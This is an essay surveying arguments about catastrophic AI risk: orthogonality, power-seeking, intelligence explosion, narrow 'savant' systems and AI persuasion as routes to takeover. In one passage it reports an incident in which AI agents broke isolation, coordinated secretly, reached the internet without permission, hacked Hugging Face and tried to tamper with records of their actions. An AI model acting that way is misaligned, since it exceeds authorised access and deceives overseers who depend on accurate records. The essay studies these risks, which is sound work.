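He uses a stock example, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will usually be its present one. He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker takes up conservation, and offer it many paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal, but only because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

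Häggström also distinguishes between considering a thought and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe it. The Go program could likewise consider whether killing everyone is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it would conclude that the killing isn't bad. If "bad" means "causes suffering", it would agree that the killing is bad and carry on anyway.

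Readers made a similar point in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong discussion started by one of the two philosophers. One reader added that people have general intelligence and still hold very different goals for years. Andrew Wiles wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a Buddhist may want to reach nirvana, and Hitler wanted to exterminate whole peoples. This is good evidence that thinking about goals doesn't lead everyone to the same ones.

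Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If we gave each an even chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all three are true would be 12.5%. Even if all three are true, we might not be safe. Bostrom discusses the possibility that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with something that feels more pleasure.

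### Can one meaning do both jobs?

The argument can use "intelligence" in one sense throughout if the word means skill at reaching goals in nearly every domain, including skill at understanding ethics. A mind could then know everything philosophers know about right and wrong and use that knowledge only to predict how people will behave. This version requires superiority in nearly every domain, but it doesn't require measuring intelligence on a single scale. Häggström himself calls intelligence multidimensional.

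Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat intelligence as the ability to predict and steer events in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition builds their conclusion into their premise. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. The objection is right that one ability can exist without the other, so evidence that AI predicts well isn't evidence that it steers well. But even a mind that was good at steering might lack the means or the desire to do it.

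The repaired argument is also weaker than it looks. Müller and Cannon had taken its defenders to mean that a superintelligence would definitely escape human control. When a reader objected that most defenders claim only that it could, they accepted that the stronger claim might not be necessary. But showing that something could happen does little to establish how likely it is. The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible, not that anyone's training methods would produce one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on a more modest version of the thesis, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular.

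Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the argument for catastrophic risk still lacks a crucial premise. Power would help with almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent agent would seize it whatever the consequences. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds.

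A refusal in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do while working on a task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to take hacking tests in isolation from one another. Instead they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that agents can ignore the limits people set for them, but it fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so Thorstad's missing premise still needs a defence.

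*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so intelligence always comes with values. That may be true of animals. But developers train language models to predict text and complete tasks, and we can't infer from evolution which values this training gives them.

### How hard is it to get smarter?

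Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, questioned how AI would come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin in the first place. He started from a formula in Bostrom's book:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a system works on improving itself, that effort grows as the system becomes more intelligent.

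Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 1, and the effort put into improving it always equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 1, growth is exponential, and the system reaches 148 after five years. If recalcitrance also always equals its intelligence, the system gains one unit a year and reaches only 6. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on recalcitrance, and Benthall complained that Bostrom had given no units for measuring it.

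The formula treats intelligence as one quantity. So does *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which places human-level AI and superintelligence on a continuum based on Legg and Hutter's score. Benthall thought we should examine particular tasks instead, and that only the tasks involved in making AI more intelligent matter for an intelligence explosion. His version of the argument therefore doesn't require a single scale of intelligence or superiority in every domain.

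He chose prediction as his test case because skill at prediction helps with almost any goal. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test flags 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, a patient who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. A more intelligent doctor could calculate this faster, but she couldn't improve on the correct answer without more information. A second, independent positive test would raise the chance to about 50%, but she would have to wait for the laboratory to run it.

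Benthall listed four ways to predict better:

- A system can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limits of its hardware.
- It could start from better initial beliefs, like the 1% in the example, but it can't know which beliefs are better without evidence.
- It can get better data, which has no obvious upper limit but has to come from the outside world.

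He concluded that a system could not set off an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code. It would need more hardware and data, which might become harder and harder to find.

Recent progress has weakened Benthall's premise about data the most. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own successful attempts at problems. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can also test changes to AI systems and keep those that speed up their own progress. The premise still holds in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow and expensive.

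The limits Benthall describes on accuracy and speed are real, but they matter only to a system close to them. Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train and run models on the same hardware, and AI now does some of this work. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Benthall also asked what a system could achieve by itself, whereas AI companies are spending enormous sums on hardware for their systems.

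Researchers have begun to measure something like recalcitrance, using a quantity r that compares the growth in AI's research effort with the rate at which discoveries get harder. If r is below 1, progress fades, as in Benthall's case, where a gain of one unit a year is a shrinking share of the total. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If AI took over all AI research, r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

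Other limits, such as the shortage of chips or the time it takes to train a new model, might well hinder an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces with a given amount of computing. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because the tasks AI can't do delay the rest. Benthall's advice to look at one task at a time has therefore held up better than his conclusion that we can dismiss an explosion.

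### Savants

Sotos (2021) thinks we should worry about systems much narrower than a superintelligence. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* defines a savant as software that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains. Pocket calculators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are both savants.

Sotos separates a central system, which does the thinking, from the peripheral systems through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and words. He argues that the danger lies in the peripheral systems. Snakes have tiny brains, but they bite about 5 million people a year and kill about 100,000 of them.

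He mainly fears that malicious people will use savant software to create a plague. He expects this danger to come before superintelligence, because a machine that excels in virtually every domain has to excel at biology too.

Sotos supposes that N people can each end civilisation, and that each has the same small chance P of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median lifetime is then about 0.69/(N × P) years. The table uses his figure of one in a million for P. The last column applies his formula to a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is about the same risk as 50,000 such people would pose together.

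| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime | Loss from adding one more person | Median lifetime with the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 9 years |
| 180,000 | 4 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

Sotos emphasises the third column, where a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one more biologist and so hardly matters. But the last column shows that a very dangerous superintelligence is unimportant only if a huge number of people can already end civilisation. With 3,000 such people, it would cut civilisation's median lifetime by more than 90%.

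His highest figure, 180,000, is also hard to believe. He got it by counting people who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had been able to end civilisation, with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year since, our chance of surviving until now would have been only about one in seven.

Sotos is still right that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence. His argument needs superiority in only one or a few domains, and it doesn't need the orthogonality thesis, because people supply the bad goals. Chan and colleagues think it might help if narrow abilities arrive first, because society could have more time to respond, but Sotos considers that interval dangerous in itself.

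### If persuasion is one of the few

The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires AI that has goals of its own, makes plans, and understands how power would help it carry them out. As with Sotala's crucial capabilities, the AI only has to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith says explicitly that it doesn't have to be a superintelligence, and his argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

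AI already beats skilled human persuaders in text conversations. Carlsmith's condition also requires that this ability bring significant power, which nobody has shown.

If AI became persuasive enough to meet the condition, it might need few other abilities. A system that can't design a weapon could persuade someone who can to do it. Sotos's calculation assumes that everyone acts independently, but he also counts words as a peripheral system, and words change what other people do. If a persuasive machine couldn't end civilisation by itself but doubled each of the 3,000 people's chances of doing so, the median lifetime would fall from 231 years to about 116, the same as if there were another 3,000 such people.

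Persuasion also makes Müller and Cannon's objection less convincing. To persuade people, a machine has to understand promises, guilt and fairness, so it would need many of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon expect to change its goals. But con artists understand these things very well and still steal, so understanding them doesn't necessarily change what someone wants.

Benthall's point about data applies more strongly to persuasion than to mathematics, because only people can show whether an argument persuades them. A system in a sealed data centre would have no data on people's reactions, while a company with a popular chatbot would have plenty.

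How persuasive an AI must be to cause a catastrophe also depends on whom it needs to persuade. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI would rely on people for energy and hardware, but that superhuman persuasion could give it great influence where a few people hold most of the power. Chan and colleagues worry that people with privileged access to advanced AI could use it to target key decision-makers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether a national AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage through persuasion and propaganda alone, and suggests that aiming for one specific capability may be much safer than building a superintelligence. It might be safer for the country that controls the system, but an AI that persuasive could also influence the officials in charge of it.
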